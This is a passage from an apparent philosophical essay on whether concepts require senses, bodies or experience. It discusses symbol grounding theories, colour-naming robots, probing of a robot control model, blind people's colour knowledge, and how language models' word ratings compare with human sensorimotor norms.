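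Barsalou classed many neural networks as amodal because their training starts from random weights, which makes it arbitrary which activation stands for which input. But he also held that similarities among amodal symbols have no systematic relation to similarities among perceptions, so the symbol for blue need be no closer to the symbol for green than to the symbol for red. Latent spaces have arbitrary coordinates, but the distances within them are not arbitrary, and the spaces of text and vision models match in part. Activations therefore fit neither of his two classes very well. He also allowed that a network that uses the same connections to perceive and to think would ground its knowledge in perception, which might cover some models trained on images.

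The philosopher Jesse Prinz defended a general thesis of this kind, concept empiricism, according to which all human concepts are copies of perceptual representations or combinations of such copies. For Prinz, a concept is a stored perceptual representation that a person can call up in working memory to stand in for a category. It refers to the kind of thing that reliably activates it and that also caused the person to form it, whatever else it resembles. The gardener's image of lavender is therefore about lavender even if it looks just as much like catmint. A network with a camera could probably meet this condition on reference.

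### Motor activity and abstract concepts

When people read the word "kick", the brain areas that control the leg often become more active. Mahon and Caramazza (2008), in *A Critical Look at the Embodied Cognition Hypothesis*, accept such findings but deny that they show what concepts consist of. A dog that has learned to expect food after a bell will salivate when it hears the bell, but salivating is not how it recognizes the bell. Similarly, activity might spread from a concept to the motor system without the motor activity being part of the concept. A successful probe of a neural network has the same limitation, because finding a pattern that accompanies a concept does not show that the concept consists of that pattern.

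The effects of brain damage are better evidence than brain activity, and they count against the strongest version of the claim. Some patients with apraxia can no longer use a hammer properly but can still name it and say what it is for. Damage to motor areas usually has only small effects on what people know about actions. However, damage to auditory areas can impair knowledge of things with characteristic sounds. Mahon and Caramazza propose a compromise in which concepts are abstract at some level, and sensory and motor information adds detail to them on particular occasions. Shea similarly views concepts as labels that give access to special-purpose systems.

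Truth, democracy and odd numbers are harder for concept empiricists to explain because they have no particular look or feel. Barsalou answers that people simulate combinations of events in the world and in their own minds. For example, someone hears that there is a balloon above a cloud, pictures it, looks out of the window and notices that the picture matches the view. On his account, the concept of truth comes from many such episodes.

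That is a reasonable start on the concept of truth, but it works less well for the concept of an odd number. A person can picture seven dancers forming pairs with one left over, but nobody can picture 799 dancers clearly enough to tell them from 798. A concept empiricist could say that the person simulates dividing 799 by two on paper. But that simulation represents oddness because of the rule it follows, and the same rule could be followed with pebbles or electronic circuits.

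### A thinker without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks whether thinking requires senses in every possible thinker, not only in people. He defines a pure thinker as a being that can think but has never had any senses, including bodily ones, and has no mental imagery either. An early relative is the floating man of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. This man comes into existence fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they do not touch, and he would still affirm that he exists. But he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers therefore imagines an AI system with no inputs at all, which starts with one plus one and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. His argument is roughly this:

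1. A pure thinker is conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible, unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise.
3. No such reason is convincing in this case.
4. Pure thinkers are therefore possible, and thinking does not require senses.

For the third premise, Chalmers considers theories that all thought consists partly of sensory states, relations to the environment, bodily processes or motor action. He finds each theory plausible for some thoughts but not all. He reports that researchers now give both modal and amodal representations a central role in human thought, and that the evidence on mathematics strongly favours amodal ones. Even if all human concepts were sensory, it would not follow that every possible thinker's concepts are. Chalmers notes that even Barsalou allows for amodal concepts in AI systems.

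A pure thinker could think about numbers, logic, itself and causes. It could wonder whether something outside it causes its thoughts, and formulate a physical theory as a set of quantities related by laws. It could not fully have the concepts of red, pain or walking. It also could not have the concepts of water or Barack Obama, because it has no connection to either, although it might describe them in abstract terms.

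By the same reasoning, a thinker without senses would have no concept of lavender. Chalmers thinks that if it could also read and write, it could get such concepts by picking up words from other speakers, though it would still have only a partial grasp of purple. He claims that a lack of senses doesn't prevent language models from being thinkers of this kind, but he doesn't claim that they are.

A critic is most likely to reject the first premise. Being able to imagine a device that prints proofs about primes doesn't settle whether its symbols are about numbers, which is the question in Harnad's puzzle. Chalmers also supposes that a pure thinker would be conscious, which makes it easier to imagine it thinking but harder to apply the example to current models. Still, someone who insists that all thought requires senses should be able to explain how the concept of two depends on them, and that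 is difficult. It is much easier to explain how the concept of lavender does, so the case for senses may have to be made separately for each concept.

### Robots that invented colour words

Robots offer a way to test whether a body matters for acquiring concepts. Around 1970, a robot called Shakey could already follow a command to approach, for example, the big pyramid in the next room. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, accepts that Shakey's symbols were connected to the world, but its programmers had worked out that connection themselves. Later robots learned words from labelled examples, but people still chose the examples and the words. Steels concludes that robots would have to create the categories and the words on their own.

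His team's best-known experiments used a guessing game about colours. The robots started with no colour categories and no words. Each round went like this:

1. Two robots look at several colour samples on a table, and one of them, the speaker, chooses a sample.
2. The speaker looks for a category that fits this sample and none of the others. A category is a region of colours around a prototype. If no category works, the speaker adds a new prototype.
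3. The speaker says its word for the category. If it has none, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".
4. The hearer looks up the category that it associates with the word and points to the sample that fits.
5. If the hearer points to the right sample, both robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. If not, they weaken the link they used.

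A hearer that does not know a word guesses its meaning from the feedback after the failed round. Words that succeed get used more, which makes them succeed more, so the group settles on one vocabulary. In a population of 20 agents, the success rate rose to nearly 100%. The samples affected which categories formed, so when the team put out only shades of blue, for example, the robots developed fine distinctions among blues.

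The agents' categories also became more alike, because the agents adjusted them according to how well they worked in the game. Agents that only practised telling samples apart, without talking, learned to do so, but their categories varied much more. This result bears on a dispute that Steels and Belpaeme describe in *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language*. People might share colour categories because of their genes, because they learn in similar ways from similar surroundings, or because talking to one another brings their categories into line. Steels and Belpaeme do not say which explanation is right, but they argue that a good design for robots should include communication.

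Steels declared the grounding problem solved because nobody had programmed categories or words into the robots or taught them with labelled examples. That is an advance on Shakey. But *Language and the game of life*, a commentary on the colour experiments, objects that colours are not typical categories and that language does much more than name things in view. The commentary argues that language's main benefit is letting people learn new categories from instruction, as someone might learn what a zebra is from "horse" and "stripes". The colour game does not test whether robots can learn this way, or whether they could use "wabado" to think about a colour that is not on the table.

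The body also plays a surprisingly small role in the experiment. In a discussion printed with the chapter, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro remarked that people could play the game sitting around a table. Steels answered that they would still need to see and point, and that bodies mattered more in another of his experiments, in which robots with different viewpoints had to develop words for spatial relations. His team often ran several agents in one robot by saving one agent's state and loading another's. The agents shared a body but kept their own categories, which suggests that the categories depended on sensing and feedback rather than on each agent having its own body.

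### The ban on supplied meaning

Taddeo and Floridi's *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005) sets the strictest limit on how much a designer can help a system before its meanings are really the designer's. Under its "zero semantical commitment condition", a solution must not rely on any meaning that the system has from the start or receives from outside. The system may have sensors, memory and learning procedures, as long as these carry no meaning themselves.

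Taddeo and Floridi argue that Harnad's theory fails this condition. If a trainer tells the network which pictures show horses, the categories come from the trainer. If the network instead looks for clusters without labels, people still build in biases about which features count, and afterwards they check whether the clusters make sense. Letting one particular horse stand for all horses would not help either, because the system has no basis for treating four legs as relevant and whiteness as irrelevant. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposals and concluded that none met the condition.

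Steels's robots arguably fail this condition too, because people designed the game and decided what would count as success, even though nobody told the robots which colours go together. In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), Taddeo and Floridi offered a solution in which an agent's symbols first get their meaning from its actions. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that this solution also fails, because nothing could meet the condition.

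Animals might not meet this condition either. Rats find their way partly with grid cells, each of which fires at regularly spaced points as the animal moves. According to *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026), this system is largely in place before the animal has explored anything, and movement then aligns it with the surroundings. If that built-in structure counts as supplied meaning, rats have no meanings of their own. But it may not count, because the cells' activity is not about any place until the rat starts to move, and in that case a designer's built-in biases may be harmless too. A more reasonable condition would only forbid designers from supplying the particular categories that the system is supposed to find.

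### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, distinguish embodiment, which is presence in physical space, from grounding, which is a consistent connection between symbols and things outside them. Robots have both, but a program that deletes a file and then finds it gone has some grounding without a body.

They define intelligence as having four abilities. They argue that one of these, prediction, requires neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text very well from its statistics. The other three, motivation, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, require an environment that responds consistently to the system's actions, but that environment can be digital. They imagine a language model with tools and a memory that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It might try selling code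 fixes and data processing, compare the income from each and do more of whichever pays better. A person helps it get through security checks and transfers money, but only on its instructions.

The argument depends on the list of four abilities, but having them is not the same as having any particular concept. The argument is most convincing for concepts of things in the digital environment, such as files, prices and refunds, because the agent can act on them and see what happens. If the same agent sold lavender plants, it might learn from complaints that they die in wet clay, but everything it knew about the plants would come through its customers. Ma and Narayanan concede that intuitions about physical things may require a body, but reply that intelligence does not require such intuitions. This leaves open whether the concept of lavender requires them.

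### Self-maintenance and sense-making

Enactivists have a different reason for requiring a body. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living cell as a network of chemical reactions that produces its own parts, including the membrane that holds the reactions together. They called this autopoiesis, or self-production. Varela and the philosophers Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo turned it into an argument about meaning, which goes roughly as follows:

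1. A living thing exists only as long as it keeps producing and repairing itself.
2. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for it, by a standard that comes from its own existence and not from an observer.
3. It regulates its behaviour to stay within the conditions it can survive. A bacterium, for example, swims towards higher concentrations of sugar.
4. Sugar therefore matters to the bacterium as food, although nothing in a sugar molecule on its own makes it food. Enactivists call this sense-making.
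5. Thinking is a more complex form of sense-making, so a system that does not maintain itself has no meanings of its own.

Di Paolo pointed out that the argument needs the third step, because self-production alone only distinguishes being alive from being dead. For things to be better or worse for an organism, it has to register that it is approaching a limit on what it can survive and act before it gets there.

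The argument offers an attractive account of original meaning, because the bacterium's standard of success does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The last step is the weakest. A bacterium cannot use its response to sugar to think that another bacterium is hungry, so sense-making alone does not supply concepts. Survival also does not seem to determine what most human concepts are about, since the gardener would live just as long if she never learned to tell lavender from cotton lavender. Enactivists can reply that people also maintain habits, skills and social roles, which have their own standards. But then concepts depend largely on standards other than staying alive, and it is less clear why only a living thing could have those standards.

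If the argument works, it excludes present language models. A model's weights stay on the disk whether its answers are good or bad, and the model does nothing to produce or repair its hardware. A robot that looks for a charger is a little closer to a living thing, but if it fails, someone can charge it a year later and it will carry on, whereas a starved bacterium eventually falls apart for good.

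But none of the five steps refers to cells or carbon. A machine that constantly had to rebuild its own parts, and would decay if it stopped, would satisfy the first two. If it also regulated its behaviour to avoid decay, it would satisfy the third. Di Paolo himself has worked with simulated robots whose control networks reorganize themselves when their internal activity leaves a stable range. An enactivist who wants to exclude every machine therefore needs a further reason to require a living metabolism.

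Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult, long-term goal in a changing world, and that a sufficiently complex goal in a digital world could demand as much intelligence. This doesn't answer the enactivists, who claim that the bacterium's goal is its own, however hard it is to achieve. Ma and Narayanan would probably not mind, since they say that an algorithm that cares about nothing could still be intelligent. They and the enactivists disagree about whether something has to matter to a system before its states can mean anything.

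### Robots that learn from images, language and movement

Vision-language-action models control robots using camera images and written instructions. Pezzulo and colleagues think these models learn in the wrong order. Developers usually start with a model trained on huge amounts of text and pictures, then train it to control movement, mostly on data that people have selected. Animals explore first, and children attach words to a world they already know how to act in. To follow a request to pass a fragile cup carefully, a person uses knowledge of where the cup is, how to hold it and what happens if it breaks. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that robots would get more reliable knowledge of this kind by exploring for themselves. That may be right, but it does not show that a system that learned from text and pictures first would lack the concept of a cup.

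These models weaken one objection to text-only models, that everything they do begins and ends with words. MolmoBot has one part that processes images and instructions, and another that uses the first part's representations and the robot's joint angles to produce movements. The second part is therefore a consumer in Millikan's sense, and its job is to move an arm. Training rewards it for matching demonstrated movements, not directly for success. But if the demonstrations mostly show the arm reaching its target, training will favour states that carry information about where things are.

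The 2026 study *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, which found MolmoBot's coarse and fine codes for distance, also examined how the network represents position. The part of the network that processes images receives no joint angles, so it has to infer the gripper's location from pictures. The researchers moved the gripper around in a simulator and found that they could read off its position from three directions in latent space. In simulated houses not used to fit the readout, these directions explained 92% of the variation in the gripper's position. The figure for the target object's position was 75%. Straight paths through the room stayed almost straight in this three-dimensional space, and distances stayed roughly in proportion.

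The network also represents whether the gripper is touching the target. A probe for contact was right 91.3% of the time in ordinary runs. Contact normally happens at a certain stage of the task, so the probe might only have detected the stage. To check, the researchers made the target appear in the gripper earlier than usual or removed it mid-grasp. The probe still did well above chance, so the network seems to track contact itself, at least in part.

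The network's representation of the wrist angle matches the physical limits of the robot's wrist, which can turn only 172.8 degrees each way and so never completes a full turn. In the part of the network that controls movement, the activations form an open arc whose ends are far apart, although the wrist positions they represent differ by only about 14 degrees. When the researchers overrode the limit in the simulator and turned the wrist all the way round, the activations in the image part returned to where they had started, but those in the movement part did not. This may have less to do with having a body than it seems, because the movement part receives the angle as a number that keeps rising past a full turn, and that format alone could produce an open arc.

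The most informative experiment changed the network's estimate of the wrist angle. Writing in a larger angle turned the wrist in the opposite direction, by about a third of a degree for each degree written in. When the researchers kept the change in place at every step, the wrist ended up off by 1.0 to 1.3 times the written angle, again in the opposite direction. If the pattern were a command, the wrist would have turned toward the larger angle. The network behaved as if it were correcting a wrist that had already turned too far.

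The gripper gave the opposite result. When the researchers changed the activations to flip the gripper's command between open and closed, the robot carried out the new command. They had found the change by working backwards from the network's output. So one pattern works as an estimate of the current state and another as an instruction, and a probe can read both but doesn't show which is which. The researchers also found similar patterns for position, wrist angle, gripper and distance in MolmoBot and two other models using recordings from real robots, but they could not move objects in the recordings to see how the patterns responded.

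The wrist pattern is plausibly about something outside language. It carries information about the wrist, the robot uses it to control the wrist, and when it is wrong the robot makes the mistake one would expect. But much the same is true of the sum in the greenhouse heater's controller, so these properties are not enough to make the pattern a concept. To show that a robot has a concept of contact, researchers would have to find that it uses the same pattern in other tasks. They could add the contact pattern to the activations of a robot that also answers questions, and ask it whether the cup would fall if the gripper opened.

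## What text-trained models and blind people know about sensory categories

People born blind and text-only models both learn the word "purple" without seeing anything purple. The psychologist Alfonso Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette in 2019 that blind people learn about red the way anyone learns about quarks or justice, from descriptions and from hearing the word used.

Blind people and text-only models provide evidence for different conclusions. A blind gardener can smell lavender, feel its stems and ask a friend what colour the flowers are. Her knowledge of colours shows that a person can learn about them without sight, but not that text alone would be enough. If a text-only model has the same knowledge, then text is enough, though perhaps only in amounts that no person could read. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, warns against treating blind people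 and language models as comparable. He thinks studies of blind people matter because they test whether understanding visual words requires visual experience.

### Animals and colours that people have never seen

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow, for example, and take yellow to be a texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults. In one task, participants sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile. These frequencies correlated between the two groups at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour.

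If blind people learned about appearance mainly from descriptions, they should have done better on colour than on texture or shape, because colour is the easiest to put into words. When sighted participants named their piles, the chance that two of the words they used for an animal matched was 0.47 for colour, 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have wings and feathers. Colour is harder to infer, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. The disagreements between blind and sighted participants fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe has the most different shape,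 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird, while 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot.

Locke could explain the colour result differently. Blind people have felt round things but have never seen white ones, so describing an animal as round may tell them more than describing it as white. Kim and colleagues can't fully exclude this, but they point out that blind people learn a good deal about colour.

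*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) compared what 20 blind and 19 sighted people knew about colour, according to Barratt, a writer for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest. The blind participants agreed less about the colours of particular things. But when asked how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour, the groups gave similar answers. Two strawberries or two fire engines probably match, for example, but two pairs of trousers may not. The groups also made similar judgments about invented objects, which nobody could have heard described before.

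Some blind participants believed that polar bears are black and explained that the color helps the bears absorb heat in the cold. Most sighted participants said that white fur hides the bears in the snow. The blind participants were wrong about the fur, though the skin under it is black. But they combined "black" with what they knew about heat and the Arctic to explain the bears' color, which is clearly more than repeating a phrase. Combining ideas in this way is much of what Evans and Camp require of a concept.

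### Two kinds of colour knowledge in the brain

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but did not use colour when asked to sort them into groups. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

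Brain scans suggest one reason for such differences. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020) compared sighted people with people blind from birth or early life. A region near the front of the brain's left side, in the anterior temporal lobe, supported knowledge of objects' colours in both groups, while other regions did so only in sighted people. The paper concludes that sighted people's brains store such knowledge in at least two forms, one derived from the senses and one from language and reasoning. *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* similarly links part of the anterior temporal lobe to things that blind people cannot perceive with any sense, such as rainbows.

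These results count against the strictest reading of Barsalou's theory, in which knowing that bananas are yellow means partly re-creating the experience of seeing yellow. The sighted group also used the brain region that doesn't depend on visual experience, so at least part of their knowledge seems to have the same form as blind people's. This weakens the possible objection that blind people have a different concept of yellow, built from other experiences.

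*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* points out that in people born blind, parts of the brain that normally process vision respond to language instead. Comparing blind and sighted people is therefore not quite a comparison of the same brain with and without vision.

The two forms of knowledge may also depend on each other. Scimex's *Language shapes how visual knowledge is stored in the brain* summarizes a study that tested how well 33 stroke patients and 35 other people matched objects to their typical colours. People with stronger connections between language areas and visual areas had clearer representations of colour in the visual areas and performed better. Language cannot be necessary for every brain that stores knowledge of objects' typical colours, because *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) reports such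 knowledge in monkeys, which have no developed language system.

### The arrangement of colours in text

According to the *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues in which language models recovered aspects of the perceptual structure of colours from text alone. Later models trained only on text can also report the colours of common objects, such as strawberries.

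Writers describe flames, sunsets and autumn leaves as red or orange, but they rarely call anything reddish green. A model that learns which words fit which contexts would therefore tend to place "red" nearer to "orange" than to "green". Barsalou expected amodal symbols to lack this kind of similarity.

As with the days of the week, the similarities alone do not determine which colour is which. Text can narrow this down by connecting red with blood and green with grass, but a text-only model has seen neither. A blind person has not seen them either, but she has felt grass and may have been told, while touching it, that it is green.

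### Ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with two large surveys that cover more than colour. (A different team ran the reverse-dictionary experiment.) In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting and easy to imagine they are. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with each of five body parts. The comparison covered about 4,442 words that appear in both surveys.

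The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The models' ratings had correlations above 0.5 with people's average ratings on most of the seven scales that did not cover the senses or movement. GPT-3.5's correlation for pleasantness was 0.90. The correlations were generally lower on the scales for the senses and movement.

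Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less:

| Model | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A third comparison combined the scales. For example, pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people's ratings as a whole place pasta nearer to noodles than to roses. The researchers measured the distances between words in each person's ratings and in each model's, then correlated the two sets of distances. In OpenAI's models, the correlation was about 0.02 lower for the sensory scales than for scales unrelated to the senses or movement, but about 0.21 lower for the movement scales. In Google's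 models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. All four models were therefore weaker on movement, but only Google's showed a clear weakness on the senses.

People may write less about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved. Xu and colleagues offer both explanations, but their data do not show which is correct.

When the researchers asked how much "you" experience something, the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. The change was sensible, because a text-only model that gave lavender a 0 for smell would have been right about itself. But it means the ratings measure what the models know about people's experience.

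### The gain from images

GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images, generally matched people's ratings better than the text-only models from the same companies. Xu and colleagues tested whether the images explained the improvement. In people's ratings, some scales, such as how easy a thing is to imagine, correlate strongly with vision, while others, such as taste, barely correlate with it. The more strongly a scale correlated with vision, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. This relationship explained about 70% of the variation in improvement between scales, compared with about 26% for Gemini and PaLM. Ratings of touch also improved, perhaps because both sight and touch provide information about an object's shape.

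The pattern is what one would expect if images helped, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too. GPT-4 agreed with individual people about taste almost as well as they agreed with one another, whereas GPT-3.5 did much worse. Images are unlikely to explain that whole difference. The companies have not published enough about their training for outsiders to separate the causes.

### Training a model on people's ratings

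A low score might mean that a model lacks knowledge of the senses or that it is bad at turning what it knows into ratings. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of 2,358 English words on the 11 Lancaster scales, then tested it on 1,572 other words.

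The distances between words in the model's ratings correlated with those in people's ratings at 0.19 before this training and 0.72 after it. The test words were new, so the model could not have memorized the answers. It had to use what it had already learned about each word, such as what people write about shouting, to predict how strongly people would connect "shouter" with hearing and with the mouth.

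The improvement carried over between languages. A copy trained on ratings of Dutch words reached 0.58 on the English ones. Those ratings covered only the six senses, but the copy's match with people on movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. A third copy, trained on multiple-choice questions about perception, improved much less at rating words, so much of what the first two copies learned was probably how to do the rating task.

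The copies still had no noses or hands after training, so lacking them cannot fully explain the low scores at the start. But the new ratings came from people who have both. Training may have taught the model general patterns in those people's experience, such as that foods score highly for both taste and smell, as well as how to use the scale. Separating these two effects would require training on very few words, or on ratings that show how to use the scale but reveal little about the senses.

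Wu and colleagues' results also complicate the claim about images. GPT-4o-mini accepts pictures, but before the extra training its ratings for vision correlated with people's at −0.08, the worst of the 11 scales. This may be partly because the researchers asked about one word at a time, while Xu and colleagues gave their models lists of words, which let the models compare words.

### Listing properties and rating them

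A model could rate words well when asked about smell or emotion but never mention either unprompted. To test for this, Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 language models to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four types: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and verbal associations. For "art", a painting would count as sensory, a feeling of awe as emotional, and "creativity" as a verbal association.

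For each type, they correlated its share of a model's answers with its share of people's answers, word by word. The best model's average correlation was about 0.37, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. All the models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. The models also resembled one another much more than people, and larger models did not reliably do better.

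The people in the original study answered in German, while the models saw English translations, so the difference in language might explain some of the gap. But a second experiment, which used a different study and another way of sorting the answers, gave a similar result. On its 236 abstract words, the best model reached about 0.36, and the human ceiling was 0.91.

That ceiling makes the gap look larger than it would be between a model and one person. It is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate groups of about 30 people, and averaging removes most individual differences. If two individuals typically correlate at r, the averages of two groups of n people correlate at

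nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 30, a result of 0.91 requires r to be only about 0.25. One person's answers would then correlate with a group's average at √(0.25 × 0.91), or about 0.48. The best model's score of 0.36 is still lower, even though it is based on the average of ten attempts, but it is much closer to 0.48 than to 0.91.

The results differed on the rating task, in which the same 21 models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's. Chlapanis and colleagues give the human ceiling as about 0.89 in their main text and 0.78 in an appendix. The second figure would leave the model almost no room to improve. Larger models generally did better on this task, and the strongest were particularly good on the senses. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.88 on the senses but only 0.12 on the scale for movement.

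So the models largely encode which words people connect with sensations and feelings, but they do not use this information as people do when listing what comes to mind. The blind participants who could name the colours of fruit but did not sort by colour showed a similar difference. Shea holds that concepts, among other things, give thinkers access to many kinds of information. The rating task suggests that the models have such access when someone names the kind of information, and the listing task suggests that they use it less often without that prompt.

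A lack of senses does not explain the gap in listing very well. If it were the main cause, models should do worst on concrete words, which name things people can see and touch. In the second experiment, every model did better on concrete words than on abstract ones, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.53, though still much worse than people. Learning from images did not obviously help. Qwen3 8B, a text model, scored 0.37 on the first set of abstract nouns, while a version of similar size that also takes images scored 0.27.

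Chlapanis and colleagues think training on text prediction makes models rely on verbal associations. Later training could also contribute, because developers teach chatbots to give informative answers, and a user who types "justice" may want a definition more than a feeling of anger. Comparing each model with a copy without this later training would help separate the two effects.

### Internal features for the senses and emotions

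To see whether the models' activations contained this information, Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on two of Google's smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B. For most of the scales, they found a feature whose activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. These included scales for the senses, even though the 4B model's own ratings on those scales correlated slightly negatively with people's. Its answers therefore didn't reliably show what a researcher could read from its activations.

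Steering gave some evidence that these features affect what the model writes. When the researchers fixed one feature at a high value, the smaller model listed more properties of the matching type: 14.7% more for the social feature and 9.4% more for the one for internal states, but only about 5% more for the sensory and motor features. Some features also responded to words outside their category. Forcing a model to mention smells more often is a fairly crude test, like making Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. A more informative test would change how strongly the model represents lavender's smell and then ask whether a bunch of lavender would hide the odour of a damp cupboard.

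### Details that a sentence implies

People often seem to fill in sensory details that a sentence leaves out. Someone who reads that an eagle is in the sky may picture it with its wings spread. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* adapted experiments on this effect to test whether models that combine text with other kinds of input also respond to implied details.

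The models were sensitive to implied colour and shape, but not to size, orientation or loudness. Even for colour and shape, they could not fully account for how people behaved in the same task. ViLT, which processes words and pictures together, predicted people's responses to shape better than CLIP, which encodes them separately, although ViLT had learned from far less data. This suggests that how a model combines words and pictures matters, as well as how many it has learned from.

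### Agreement with people as a test of concepts

A program that looked up each word in a stored copy of the Lancaster Norms would match the average human ratings perfectly without having any concepts. Good ratings are better evidence of concepts when a model produces them for words whose ratings it has never seen, as GPT-4o-mini did after its extra training. But a model could rate "lavender" well using information about how people talk about lavender, even if none of its states were about the plant.

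A thinker can have a concept without matching sighted people's ratings. A blind gardener who has grown lavender for years should answer 0 when asked how much she experiences it by seeing it, while sighted people's average would be much higher. She still has the concept of lavender, since she can recognize the plant by its smell, think about where to put it and correct a friend who confuses it with rosemary.

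Tests of inference avoid some of these problems because they measure what a thinker can do with the knowledge. In a passage that Trott quotes, Kim and colleagues argued in 2021 that blind people, unlike the text-analysis programs of that time, build what they hear into theories of why things have their colours. Current models can produce such explanations, but the explanations may have been in their training text. The invented objects from the colour study would make a better test. A researcher could describe an unfamiliar fruit and an unfamiliar tool to a text-only model, ask which is more likely to have the same colour every time, and then add that the tool's colour warns people that it is hot. A model that understood why colours are consistent should change its answer about the tool but not about the fruit.

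## Whether concepts require lived experience

A text-only model may never have had any experiences, unlike a blind gardener, who has never seen purple but has had many other experiences. Philosophers call a state conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone smells lavender or has a headache. Some think a few special concepts require conscious experience, and others think all meaning depends on it.

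### Experience and the body

The claim that concepts require experience is different from the claim that they require a body. MolmoBot has an arm, and its network represents whether the gripper is touching the target, but that is no reason to think that touching a cup feels like anything to the robot. People in dreamless sleep also have bodies, which keep breathing and digesting, but they experience none of it.

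Experience without a normal body is harder to find, so philosophers imagine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes an exact copy of a woman's brain floating in a vat of life-sustaining liquid, while a computer gives it the same stimulation that the original receives. When the woman lies on a beach and believes that she is doing so, the copy seems to have the same experience and a matching belief, although its belief is false. The philosopher Robert Wilson objects that people's intuitions about such brains depend on theories they already hold. Dreams are a more familiar but less complete example, since people can dream of running while their legs lie still.

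### Mary's black-and-white room

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the best-known story about experience and knowledge in 1982. Mary, a brilliant scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from black-and-white books and television. She learns all the physical facts about colour vision, including which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina and how this leads people to say "The sky is blue". One day she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something. In a later version, reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *Jackson quotes* (2009), he adds that she will not say "ho, hum" when she sees red.

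Jackson used the story against physicalism, the view that the world is completely physical:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about human colour vision.
2. There is something about human colour vision that she cannot know until she leaves.
3. Some facts about human colour vision are therefore not physical.

Jackson later changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he argues that someone with enough physical information could in principle deduce the redness of red things, however impossible that seems. He also came to think that Mary learns nothing new about the world when she sees red. She enters a new kind of state, and knowing what seeing red is like is presumably the ability to recognise, remember and imagine that state.

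Before her release, Mary could already say that tomatoes are red and explain why. If seeing one gives her a concept that she could not have had before, then at least one concept requires experience, whether or not physicalism is true.

### Phenomenal concepts

A phenomenal concept is a concept of an experience that is supposedly available only to someone who has had that experience. Many physicalists use the idea to answer Jackson. Someone who knows that Mark Twain was a writer can still learn that Samuel Clemens was a writer, which is a new thought about the same fact. Mary might similarly gain a new concept of a physical state she already knew all about, and so have new thoughts without discovering anything non-physical.

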